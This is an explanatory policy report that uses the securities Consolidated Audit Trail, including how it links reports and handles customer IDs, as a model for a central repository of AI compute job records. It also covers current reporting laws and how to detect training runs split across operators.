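# The securities Consolidated Audit Trail as a model for a central repository of compute records

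## What the Consolidated Audit Trail is and why it is compared with compute records

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database that lets US regulators follow every order for listed stocks, listed options and over-the-counter stocks from when an investor places it until it trades or is cancelled. Exchanges and brokerage firms submit their records to it. The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees these markets.

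Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, done in data centers whose owners already log who used which machines and for how long. A regulator that wants to use those logs has to decide whether to collect them in its own central repository or leave them with the companies until it requests them. Securities regulators have decades of experience with both arrangements, which is why compute records are compared with the Consolidated Audit Trail.

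### From blue sheets to Rule 613

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a security, say 500 shares of a company at no more than $20 each. An investor usually gives it to a broker-dealer, a firm that trades for customers or for itself. The broker-dealer may fill the order from its own holdings, pass it to another firm, or send it to an exchange, a marketplace that matches buyers with sellers. It may also split the order and send the pieces to different places. Records of a single investor's order can therefore be spread across several firms, each of which sees only its own part.

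The SEC leaves much of the daily policing to self-regulatory organizations (SROs). An SRO is an exchange or a securities association that must make its members obey federal securities law and its own rules. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) puts the number of SROs at 29. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees broker-dealers, is the only association among them.

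For several decades, regulators who wanted information about a trade sent broker-dealers a paper questionnaire, called a "blue sheet" after its color. In the late 1980s, as trading grew, the SEC and the SROs replaced the paper with a standard electronic format, the Electronic Blue Sheets (EBS). As with the paper form, the firm looks up its records and sends them when a regulator asks.

Two standing audit trails followed, and both came out of settlements of SEC cases. In 1996 a settled order required FINRA's predecessor to build the Order Audit Trail System (OATS), a time-ordered record of orders and trades in Nasdaq-listed stocks. OATS later expanded to cover over-the-counter stocks and all exchange-listed stocks. A settlement in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to build the equivalent for options, the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System (COATS).

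Neither covered the whole market. FINRA tried to fill the gaps in OATS by adding order and trade data from other SROs, but the SEC's concept release describes assembling one trail from all these sources as slow and prone to error. Someone first had to translate the records into a common format. Even then, some sets of records shared no field for matching them, or shared one that was too coarse. The SEC's *Statement on CAT Funding* says the SROs had, at best, "a fragmented view of important market data".

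The SEC proposed Rule 613 in May 2010, three weeks after a sudden market plunge known as the flash crash, and adopted it in 2012. The rule required the SROs to write a joint plan, subject to the SEC's approval, then build and run the CAT under it. The finished trail was to show each order's origin and every later change, routing, cancellation and execution, along with the broker-dealers that handled it.

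The main dates are these:

- **2010:** the SEC proposes Rule 613.
- **2012:** the SEC adopts it.
- **2016:** the SEC approves the SROs' plan, the CAT NMS Plan ("NMS" stands for national market system).
- **July 2024:** the SROs tell the SEC that the CAT is fully in place.
- **November 2026:** the SEC proposes to take the system over from the SROs, as Randall (2026) reported in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*.

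FINRA retired OATS in September 2021, after it judged the CAT's data reliable enough. The blue sheets are still in use, partly because the SEC later let the SROs remove customers' personal information from the CAT. Regulators therefore still use other sources, including the blue sheets, for some of the information the CAT was meant to hold under the 2016 plan. US securities regulation thus uses a central store alongside a request system, and the CAT's history partly shows what each does badly without the other.

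### What a data center already records

The basic unit on the computing side is the AI accelerator, a chip designed to run AI software quickly. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulate AI, defines the other terms. A node is a single computer, which may hold several accelerators. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that can work together on one task, and a data center is a building that houses, powers and cools clusters. A workload, or job, is one computational task. The jobs that interest regulators most are training runs, in which a developer fits a model to data, often using thousands of accelerators.

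The usual measure of a job's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication or one addition. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the standard way to work it out from an operator's records:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second of one accelerator × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. If a customer runs 10,000 accelerators for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilization, the total is about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip's peak speed, the number of chips and the running time are easy to find because the customer is billed for a type of chip, a quantity and a length of time, but utilization is harder. An operator that does not measure it can assume a default figure or infer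 one from power use, and the total is then only as accurate as that figure.

A job scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, typically logs which account started each job, which nodes it ran on, and when it began and ended. The billing system records much the same usage in terms of money. *Governing Through the Cloud* sorts the data cloud companies hold into five kinds and rates how easily a customer could distort each.

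| Kind of data | Examples | Does the provider hold it already? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, IP address | Yes | Yes, customers can fake much of it |
| Billing data | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, network traffic between nodes | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
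| Node measurements | How busy each accelerator and its memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No | The provider normally cannot look |

The ratings are based on conversations and on the published privacy policies of six providers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller CoreWeave, so they describe the commercial cloud in early 2024. A company that trains models in its own data center has no customer to bill, but its scheduler still keeps a log. The paper's proposals are meant to cover such companies too, so that no company can avoid them by calling its work internal.

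The table also shows that the figures hardest to falsify are those for how much computation took place. To act on them, a regulator would need the customer's name, which is among the easiest details to fake. The regulator also couldn't determine for certain what a job was for from the records that providers routinely hold.

A compute job record lists who ran a workload, which chips they used, when it ran, how long it took and how much computation it used. It is less detailed than telemetry, the measurements that individual chips and machines automatically produce every few seconds or minutes.

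### One store, or records on request

A central repository of compute job records, modeled on the CAT, would be a single store to which every compute operator reports and which the regulator can search without asking anyone. (A compute operator is a company that runs a data center or a cluster of AI chips, for itself or for customers.) The alternative is operator-held records, where each operator must keep its job records for a set time and hand them over, or open them to inspection, when the regulator asks. The blue sheets work this way. A regulator could also combine the two by keeping a central index of only codes, totals or cryptographic fingerprints and leaving the full records with the operators. Which of these a regulator should choose depends on what each would detect, what it would cost, what it would expose to thieves or to the government, and who would control and pay for it.

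The CAT is relevant because it addresses activity spread over several firms. A trader can route orders through several brokers so that none of them sees the pattern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the same weakness in computing, where a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among other providers or other countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that audits of single cloud companies would probably need a way for the companies to share information.

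The comparison between trading and computing has limits. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both record it, and a regulator can compare the two records. A computing job is normally recorded by only one operator, so the regulator has to trust that record unless it finds an outside check, such as the electricity bill. Computing jobs, or at least the biggest ones, are also harder to split up than trades. *Governing Through the Cloud* noted in 2024 that training a large system required chips in one place.

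Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the CAT with compute records. Writers on AI governance do borrow from finance, but mostly the idea of "know your customer" (KYC), the duty of banks to check who their clients are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) both use it. The second also proposes something close to a CAT, though it doesn't name it, in which chips would log large-scale use automatically and send the details to an oversight body. *Governing Through the Cloud* makes the nearest comparison to securities records, likening the records of cloud companies to those that financial and telecommunications firms must keep for law enforcement. That is a precedent for keeping records, but the paper leans towards leaving them with the companies. In many cases, compute providers would hold the information and release it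 only under existing legal powers, with advance reporting for cases such as a large training run.

### What the law makes companies report today

No law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require operators to routinely send job records to a regulator. Reporting duties for AI fall mostly on model developers, and those on data centers cover their equipment or their energy and water use.

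The broadest US attempt was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 operations, including the security measures around them and the results of safety tests. Anyone with a cluster that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 of the chips in the example above) also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Unlike a job record, a capacity figure doesn't show what computations the cluster actually ran. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

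The Commerce Department had proposed two sets of rules in 2024, but neither was final when the order was revoked. The September proposal would have required the order's reports on models and clusters every quarter, still without job records. The January proposal, which drew on an earlier order, Executive Order 13984 of 2021, would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the department when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Of all these measures, this reporting requirement came closest to a job record because the cloud company itself would have reported on a particular customer's run, though it covered only foreign customers and certain models.

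The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP in training, the point at which the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must also document how much computation the training took and give that documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. This resembles operator-held records on a small scale, but the developer keeps the records, and they describe a finished model instead of a list of jobs. A separate EU directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance.

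California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025) require developers of the most computation-heavy models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither law requires them to send the state records of their computing jobs.

Several federal bills of 2026 take the same approach. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June, includes transparency and incident-reporting duties and a role for independent verifiers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who would report accidents to a center in the Commerce Department. Roll Call reported that a document from one sponsor's office said the draft would "federalize"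 the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Another U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would also have developers report to the Commerce Department. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, proposes federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy the most advanced models. In the Senate, Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government access to the models themselves. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the bill defines these models by their capabilities rather than by a fixed amount of computation.

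Two other bills from that autumn cover data centers directly, but are meant to address their effects on neighbors. One would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The other, the Data Center Oversight Act, would require operators to disclose who owns a facility and how much energy and water it uses. The maximum fine would be $1 million a day, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). A regulator could learn from these disclosures how much electricity a facility used, but not who had used its chips.

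Under US export controls on advanced chips, some foreign data centers can get advance approval to receive controlled chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that these data centers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The reports count chips but do not list computing jobs. As of July 2026, the export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, though a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department do so. The paper suggests an audit if cloud access is regulated. Twice a year, cloud companies would report the total FLOP each large customer had used, supported by billing and utilization records. The Commerce Department or its auditors would still get only a total for each customer, and the cloud company would keep the log of separate jobs.

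## How the audit trail links separate reports into one order history

Each firm reports only its own part of an order's history to the CAT, and FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the database, joins the reports afterwards. The 154 trillion events of 2024 average about 611 billion for each of 252 trading days, so software has to do the joining. The software matches identifiers, so firms with separate computer systems have to write the same codes in exactly the same way.

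### Who reports and what they report

A broker-dealer files a New Order report with the CAT when a customer gives it an order or it creates one for itself. It files an Order Route report when it sends the order elsewhere, and an Order Accepted report when it accepts an order from another broker-dealer. Further reports cover changes, cancellations and trades. Exchanges report the same stages for the orders that reach them. After a trade, broker-dealers report how they divided the shares among accounts.

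CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026) requires each broker-dealer to describe an event from its own side. A New Order or Order Accepted report gives the instructions the firm received, while an Order Route report gives the instructions it sent on. A regulator can compare the two to see whether the firm changed a customer's instructions.

The trail has some gaps. If a broker-dealer routes an order to a foreign firm that does not report to the CAT, the trail ends with the broker-dealer's route report. The SEC has also exempted some activity that is expensive to record. Traders on exchange floors do not have to report certain spoken orders and quotes until the end of July 2030. Since January 2026, firms have not had to report electronic price quotes that need a further step before a trade can happen.

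### The daisy chain

Every firm numbers its orders in its own way. The order ID on a CAT report is the firm's internal number, and another firm may be using the same number for a different order. FINRA CAT therefore matches reports on a combination of fields, called a linkage key. These four keys do most of the work for orders:

| Key | What it joins | Fields that must match |
|---|---|---|
| Order key | Reports on one order within one firm | Date, firm, security, order ID |
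| Prior order key | A changed order and its earlier version | Date, firm, security, previous order ID |
| Parent order key | An order and the smaller orders a firm cuts from it | Date, firm, security, parent's order ID |
| Route key | The sender's report and the receiver's report | Date, sender, receiver, security, routed order ID |

The routed order ID is a number that the sender attaches to an order when passing it on. The receiver copies the number into its own report, so the sender's and receiver's reports both contain it. For orders sent to an exchange, the route key also includes a code for the session, which is the connection through which the order arrived.

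FINRA CAT uses these keys to link each report to the next. The order key connects a customer's original order to the broker-dealer's route report, the route key connects the route report to the receiver's report, and the receiver's own order key connects the receiver's report to the report of whatever happened next. The plan calls this a "daisy chain". FINRA CAT then gives all the linked reports a single CAT-Order-ID, which a regulator can use to retrieve the whole history.

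SROs assign short codes to their members, and two SROs may give the same code to different firms. Firms therefore put their registration number in front of the code in the sender and receiver fields. For example, a firm with registration number 123 and code ABC is entered as 123:ABC. Most broker-dealers have several codes, so the sender and the receiver must agree in advance on which ones to use. FINRA CAT publishes a default code for each firm every day for use when there is no agreement.

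### One order and its ten reports

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares of a company. Broker A sends 600 to an exchange and 400 to Venue V, a trading system run by another broker-dealer. The exchange fills all 600. Venue V fills 150, and the customer then cancels the remaining 250. In simplified form, the CAT receives these reports:

| No. | Reporter | Event | Shares | Identifiers |
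|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broker A | New order | 1,000 | Order A-77, account code F-123 |
| 2 | Broker A | Route to the exchange | 600 | Order A-77, routed ID R-1 |
| 3 | Exchange | Order received | 600 | Routed ID R-1, order X-5 |
| 4 | Broker A | Route to Venue V | 400 | Order A-77, routed ID R-2 |
| 5 | Venue V | Order accepted | 400 | Routed ID R-2, order V-9 |
| 6 | Exchange | Trade | 600 | Order X-5 |
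| 7 | Venue V | Trade | 150 | Order V-9 |
| 8 | Broker A | Route cancelled | 250 | Order A-77, routed ID R-2 |
| 9 | Venue V | Order cancelled | 250 | Order V-9 |
| 10 | Broker A | Order cancelled | 250 | Order A-77 |

A-77 joins Broker A's five reports. R-1 connects them to the exchange's two reports, which share X-5, and R-2 connects them to Venue V's three reports, which share V-9. All ten reports then get the same CAT-Order-ID. The 600 and 150 shares traded and the 250 cancelled account for all 1,000 shares.

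Suppose Venue V's software drops the hyphen and reports R2 instead of R-2. Reports 4 and 5 no longer match, and the history splits in two. One part contains Broker A's reports and the exchange's. It shows an order for 1,000 shares, of which 600 traded and 250 were cancelled, with nothing to explain the other 150. The other part contains Venue V's three reports. They still name Broker A as the sender, but they don't show which of its orders this was. They have no link to the customer, because only report 1 has the account code. A regulator searching for that customer's trades would miss the 150 shares.

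A single wrong character in an order ID is enough to prevent two firms' reports from being linked. CAT NMS Plan's *For orders received electronically from another CAT Reporter*, an official answer to a question from reporting firms, gives the example of an order routed under the ID AB_0001. If the receiving firm reports the ID as AB001, the two reports can't be linked.

Reusing an identifier also causes errors. If Broker A gave the ID R-2 to two orders for the same stock that it sent to Venue V on the same day, FINRA CAT could not tell them apart and would return errors for all the reports with that route key. FINRA CAT is stricter about repeated order keys and rejects every event that has one.

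FINRA CAT would miss some mistakes. It checks that an account code exists and was valid on the day of the order. If Broker A entered another customer's valid code, the order would pass that check and the ten reports would link correctly into one history, but that history would be attached to the wrong customer.

### Deadlines, corrections and deletion

The timetable counts from the day of the trade, called T. All times are Eastern Time.

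| Deadline | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| T+1, 8 a.m. | Exchanges and broker-dealers have sent their reports |
| T+1, noon | FINRA CAT has made its first checks and told firms about errors |
| T+2, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw data |
| T+3, 8 a.m. | Firms have sent their corrections |
| T+6, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the corrected and linked data |

Regulators can thus see all ten reports in the example by the second day, but they may have to wait until the sixth for the corrected history. The CAT is therefore useful for investigating trades but too slow to stop them. The same delay would matter less for computing, because a regulator that received linked records six days after each day of a month-long training run would still have weeks to act.

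Each report also has its own record number, made up of the date and a number the firm chooses. When FINRA CAT finds an error, it gives the error a number too and sends it back to the firm. The firm includes these numbers when it submits the corrected report, so that FINRA CAT can find the faulty record among billions of others.

The deadlines are a compromise between accuracy and cost, because FINRA CAT has to redo some of the linking when late or corrected reports come in. In September 2025 the SEC relaxed the linking deadlines and the rules on re-processing late records to save money. That December the SROs sought comments on going further, without formally proposing it. Firms would be notified of linkage errors only twice, at 8 a.m. on T+2 and on T+3. They could still send corrections later, but those would be marked late, and the firms would not find out whether they had worked. Industry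 groups worried that the shorter window would raise firms' costs and compliance risks, and the SROs worried that it might make the data less accurate. In April 2026 the SEC asked for other ways to save money.

It also asked whether the CAT should have to meet a specified error rate, and how to calculate one. The rate depends heavily on whether it counts failed links or incomplete order histories. Joining the ten reports in the example takes nine links. If 1% of links failed, independently of each other, about 8.6% of such orders would have an incomplete history (1 − 0.99^9). For anyone trying to follow activity across several firms, the share of complete histories is the more useful figure.

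Firms do not have to keep all this data in the CAT forever. On March 27, 2026, in SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), the commission approved a package of savings that the SROs had proposed in December. The SROs may now delete:

- all CAT data older than three years;
- quotes from options market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell options, after six months;
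- market-wide data on options quotes after six months;
- the intermediate versions of the data, which FINRA CAT produces before the final one on T+6, after 15 days.

Options quotes are an obvious target because there are so many of them. SEC staff calculated that the median daily number rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The three-year limit has a wider effect, because an investigator looking into an older order may have to ask the individual firms for their records, if they still have them.

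### From account codes to a customer code

The CAT-Order-ID connects the reports on one order, but a regulator who wants to follow one person across many orders and several broker-dealers needs a different code.

Each broker-dealer first gives every trading account a Firm Designated ID (FDID), such as F-123 in the example. The CAT NMS Plan specifications require the FDID to be unique within the firm and to stay the same over time and across every system the firm reports from. A firm may change it only in special cases, such as a move to new software. A customer account's FDID can't be the actual account number. If a new account doesn't have an FDID yet, the firm can enter "PENDING", but since September 2025 it has had to supply the real FDID by 8 a.m. on T+3.

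An FDID means nothing outside the firm that created it. If the customer in the example also has an account at Broker C, that firm will use an unrelated code, say K-88. What the two accounts do have in common, for an American, is the owner's Social Security number or other taxpayer number. The 2016 plan would have had the CAT collect those numbers. The SROs, working with SEC staff and security experts from brokerage firms, later found a way to use them without collecting them:

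1. The broker-dealer converts the taxpayer number into another value, the Transformed Identifier (TID). It sends only the TID, so the taxpayer number never leaves the firm.
2. An isolated database, which holds the TID apart from everything else firms report, converts it a second time. The result is the CAT Customer ID (CCID).

The CCID is *g*(*f*(taxpayer number)), where *f* is the conversion at the broker-dealer and *g* is the conversion in the isolated database. Because every broker-dealer uses the same *f*, the same taxpayer number gives the same TID and therefore the same CCID. F-123 and K-88 both lead to one CCID, which a regulator with a specific regulatory purpose can use to gather everything the customer traded through either firm. The regulator has to ask a broker-dealer who the customer is, because the CAT no longer has to collect names and addresses.

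The method is weaker for foreign customers. A foreign customer with two government-issued IDs can give a different one to each of two broker-dealers and end up with two CCIDs. The SEC has acknowledged that this may make it harder to see the full extent of the customer's trading. A repository of compute job records that used the same method would have the same weakness, because foreign developers could rent chips from two US cloud companies under different IDs.

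In December 2025 the SROs also asked for views on dropping CCIDs to save money. Industry groups warned that regulators would then send broker-dealers more blue sheet requests and other inquiries, which the firms would have to answer by hand and at their own expense. So even firms that complain about the cost of the CAT saw some value in the customer code. The New York Stock Exchange had already told the SEC that its exchanges needed the codes to do their regulatory work effectively.

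### What linkage depends on

Linking reports requires shared identifiers, and keeping them consistent takes constant work. Exchanges label orders differently, so CAT NMS Plan's *Order and Quote Routing Field Mapping Between CAT and Exchanges* (2026) explains which values broker-dealers should enter to make their route reports match each exchange's records. Each new exchange requires a new section. Security symbols must also be consistent because they are part of the order and route keys, so FINRA CAT publishes updated symbol lists every day and rejects reports that use an outdated symbol. Between late January and late June 2026, the operators issued five versions of the broker-dealers' specifications, partly to add codes for new exchanges.

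A common format would make the reports cheaper to process. FINRA CAT accepts two types of text file, and firms can write some of the contents in more than one way. In one example from the CAT NMS Plan specifications, the same field holds an ordinary date and time for one order and a 19-digit number for the next. FINRA CAT has to use computing power to convert such data into a single form. The SEC says its staff have found that this can also cause problems later, when they process and interpret the data. The commission has asked whether firms should report in a standard such as FIX, which many of them already use to send each other orders. In a 2023 letter, two industry groups argued that matching senders' and receivers' reports might have been easier if the reports had been taken directly from firms' FIX systems instead of from records made later in the process.

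Synchronized clocks are needed for a different reason. FINRA CAT does not use the time of day to link reports, only the date, so a clock that is slightly wrong will not normally break the chain. But regulators need accurate times to work out what happened first, for instance whether a broker-dealer traded for itself just before it filled a customer's order. The SEC's November 2026 proposal would write clock rules into federal regulation. As Legis1 reported, firms would have to:

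- keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards;
- keep clocks used only for manual order events and allocation reports within one second;
- check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day;
- keep the logs of these checks for at least three years.

Two clocks that both meet the 50-millisecond rule can differ by 100 milliseconds if one is fast and the other slow, so an exchange could appear to receive an order before the broker-dealer sent it. Electronic reports must give the time to the millisecond and may give it to the nanosecond, though the clocks are far less accurate than that. When two events at different firms are less than 100 milliseconds apart, their timestamps alone can't show which came first. The links between reports sometimes can, because a firm must send an order before anyone can receive it.

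Compute records would not need such fine timing. A clock error of one minute changes the measured length of a 30-day training run by about 0.002%. The error would matter more if a regulator wanted to compare an operator's log minute by minute with other records, such as electricity meter readings.

Two-sided reporting, in which both the sender and the receiver report a routed order, is harder to reproduce. If Venue V had failed to report, Broker A's route report would still show 400 shares sent there. The rule has exceptions. When a receiver rejects an order, only the sender reports it and marks it as rejected. When a receiver cancels an order on its own initiative, the sender does not have to report the cancelled route.

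Some trading firms consider the second report a waste. The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade with their own money, has urged the SEC to end duplicate reports of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, wants the CAT to rely on data from the exchanges where possible. In April 2026 the SEC asked whether reports from only one side would be materially less accurate, and whether regulators would lose anything they now use. Collecting reports from one side would be cheaper, and the exchange's record may be enough for an order sent to an exchange. But if that record were missing or wrong, the regulator would have no second report in the CAT to check it against.

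A computing job normally leaves only the operator's record, so the closest equivalent to the CAT's arrangement would be for the developer and the operator hosting the training run to each report it under the same job number. When a company trains a model in its own data center, it is both developer and operator, so a second report would add no independent check.

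## The case for a central repository of compute job records

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the main limitation of cloud companies' records is that nobody combines them across companies. They also leave out the computing that developers do in their own data centers. The case for a central repository is that a regulator could combine all these records before it suspects anyone in particular.

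### What researchers and lawmakers have proposed

Most proposals for central reporting would not create a database of jobs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early survey of how governments could use chips to regulate AI, suggests that cloud companies check who their customers are and report large amounts of computation to regulators. It also considers an international registry of AI chips, to which makers and sellers would report each transfer. The registry would show who owns the chips, but most developers rent theirs, so a regulator would also need the cloud companies' reports. The paper warns that a regulator holding such reports would be an unusually attractive target for spies.

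*Governing Through the Cloud* would leave most records with the cloud companies but considers it crucial to standardize and combine their reports, so that developers can't escape the rules by dividing their work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a global registry of chip production and sales, which inspectors would compare with factory logs, customs papers, and large cloud companies' purchase and deployment data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a registry of computing jobs, but the data-center operators would keep it. In Congress, Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would create a public registry of the most advanced models, as King & Spalding report, but it would not list the jobs that produced them.

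*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) comes closest to proposing a central repository. "Compute structuring" means splitting or disguising computing jobs to avoid regulation, much as money launderers split large payments to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Seferis and Fist want cloud companies to report large jobs to each other or to a central regulator, using customer codes instead of names. They suggest monitoring jobs from about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 limit in the former US executive order, because several smaller jobs may add up to one large run. They think this is practical because they expect that fewer than ten companies will be able to host the largest training runs, and those companies already collect most of the data. They think the main obstacle is political, since countries with different laws would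 have to agree on a common system.

Their paper covers how to detect split runs, but not how long a regulator should keep the records or what else it could use them for. A full equivalent of the CAT would go further than any of these proposals.

### Records a regulator doesn't know to ask for

When operators hold the records, the regulator has to decide whom to ask and what to ask about. It may never have heard of the customer, or may not suspect that a particular operator hosted part of a run. A report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre distinguishes checking the declared size of a training run from making sure that no run has gone undeclared. Requesting records from operators is much better suited to the first task.

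An operator can leave a job out of a central repository, so the regulator also has to check whether the reported jobs account for all the operator's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its whole approach on this kind of accounting, in which a company or country shows that all its large-scale AI computing went to permitted uses.

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. An operator with 40,000 chips has 86.4 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If its job records add up to 60 million, the other 26.4 million need an explanation. Some chips will have been idle or under repair, and some will have run jobs too small to report. If that doesn't account for the whole gap, the regulator has a reason to inspect.

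The number of chips has to come from a source other than the job records, such as a chip registry or export paperwork. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a similar check, in which a government platform would automatically compare customer reports with export licenses and shipping records and flag missing reports. If Congress passes the Data Center Oversight Act, the regulator could use its disclosures to find operators that file nothing. Edwards reported that under the Act, the Energy Information Administration would collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centers.

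A regulator could do the same accounting by asking every operator for its totals, but it would have to repeat the request every few months and would not learn which customers had used the compute. If it also collected and kept records of individual jobs, it would already have much of a central repository.

### Why file early

Central filing also limits what an operator can change afterwards. If the operator has to file a record when a job starts and update it until the job ends, it must decide what to report before anyone knows which jobs will matter. If it later alters its own log, the regulator still has the earlier version.

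An inspection announced in advance gives people time to prepare. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a 2026 US indictment of three men connected to the server maker Super Micro. They allegedly conspired to smuggle servers to China in a scheme that used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. The case was about missing equipment, but job logs are easier to fake than servers.

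A record filed early can still be false. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that when a developer owns its data center, or has close financial ties to the company that does, both have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses one possible check, which is to rerun part of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust. But this requires the developer's code and data, which no job record would contain.

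Frequent filing also matters because a 90-day training run could start and finish between two of the twice-yearly reports proposed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

### What a job record would contain

A useful record could be short. The table shows what one might look like for a quarter of a large training run, with the nearest equivalent in the CAT.

| Field | Example | Closest CAT equivalent |
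|---|---|---|
| Operator | Operator A | The reporting firm's registration number and code |
| Job number | A-501 | Order ID |
| Customer code | C-900 | CAT Customer ID (CCID) |
| Chip type and count | 8,040 chips of one model | Security symbol and number of shares |
| Start and end | March 1 to May 30 | Times of the first and last reports on an order |
| Estimated FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 | None |
| Workload class | Training | None |
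| Linked jobs | None declared | Previous, parent and routed order IDs |

An operator could fill in most of this from its scheduler and billing system. Each customer's code would have to be the same at every operator, so someone would have to issue the codes or set a common method for making them, as the CAT does with taxpayer numbers.

The FLOP figure is an estimate, whereas a broker knows exactly how many shares it bought. If one operator assumes that its chips run at 40% of their peak speed and another assumes 30%, they will report 2.5 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^25 for identical jobs. All operators therefore need the same counting rule. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly argues that developers could game their own figures if the rules varied with context or left out repeated calculations and abandoned branches of training. An operator's figure is less open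 to gaming by omitting such work, because the chips are busy whether or not the developer keeps the result.

The workload class is harder to establish. Under Seferis and Fist's method, a job counts as training if the customer declares it as such. Otherwise the operator compares three measurements with fixed limits:

- the total number of operations;
- the number of operations per second;
- the speed of the connections between machines.

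A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and one that reaches only one or two counts as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add fake activity to disguise a training job but can't remove the computation and communication that training needs. They accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* is more cautious and says that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) addresses the same problem, since detecting a run split across operators depends on each operator classifying its own part correctly.

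Fixed measurements also have a legal advantage. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the US government can probably require cloud companies to report objective figures such as computing power used or training time. Requiring subjective assessments is more likely to violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 depended partly on what a model might be capable of, but didn't say how to determine that. A class based on published limits would avoid much of this problem.

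The last field is the least reliable. A broker-dealer that receives an order gets the sender's ID with it, but an operator normally can't tell that a job continues training a model from another company's data center. The customer would have to declare the link, and a customer trying to hide a run would leave the field blank. The repository would therefore have to rely mainly on the customer code to link such jobs.

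The repository would hold far fewer records than the CAT, which takes in hundreds of billions of events every trading day. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a job of 10^24 FLOP would need about 320 chips for 90 days. A million such chips running continuously could complete at most about 3,100 jobs of that size in 90 days.

### A training run split among four operators

Now suppose that the law requires developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and that one developer wants to train a model of about that size in secret. With the same chips, the run takes:

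10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, that is roughly 32,000 chips. The number depends heavily on the assumed speed of each chip. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimated in 2024 that a run of this size would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips over the same period, which implies about half as many useful operations per second per chip.

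The developer divides the run equally among four operators. Each supplies about 8,000 chips for 90 days and sees 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the limit. None of them has reason to think the customer must file a report with the government.

There are two main ways to split the run. The four parts can run at the same time, each training a copy of the model on different data and regularly exchanging updates with the others. Or they can run one after another, with each operator's chips continuing from the previous operator's partly trained model. The first way used to be impractical because the copies had to exchange so much data. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, writes that recent advances have made large training runs on scattered hardware more feasible. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that such runs will be hard to detect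 unless cloud companies share information.

With a shared customer code, the regulator would find four records under C-900 and add them up:

| Who is looking | Chips | FLOP after 90 days | Against the 10^26 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one operator | about 8,000 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% |
| Regulator with all four records | about 32,000 | 10^26 | 100% |

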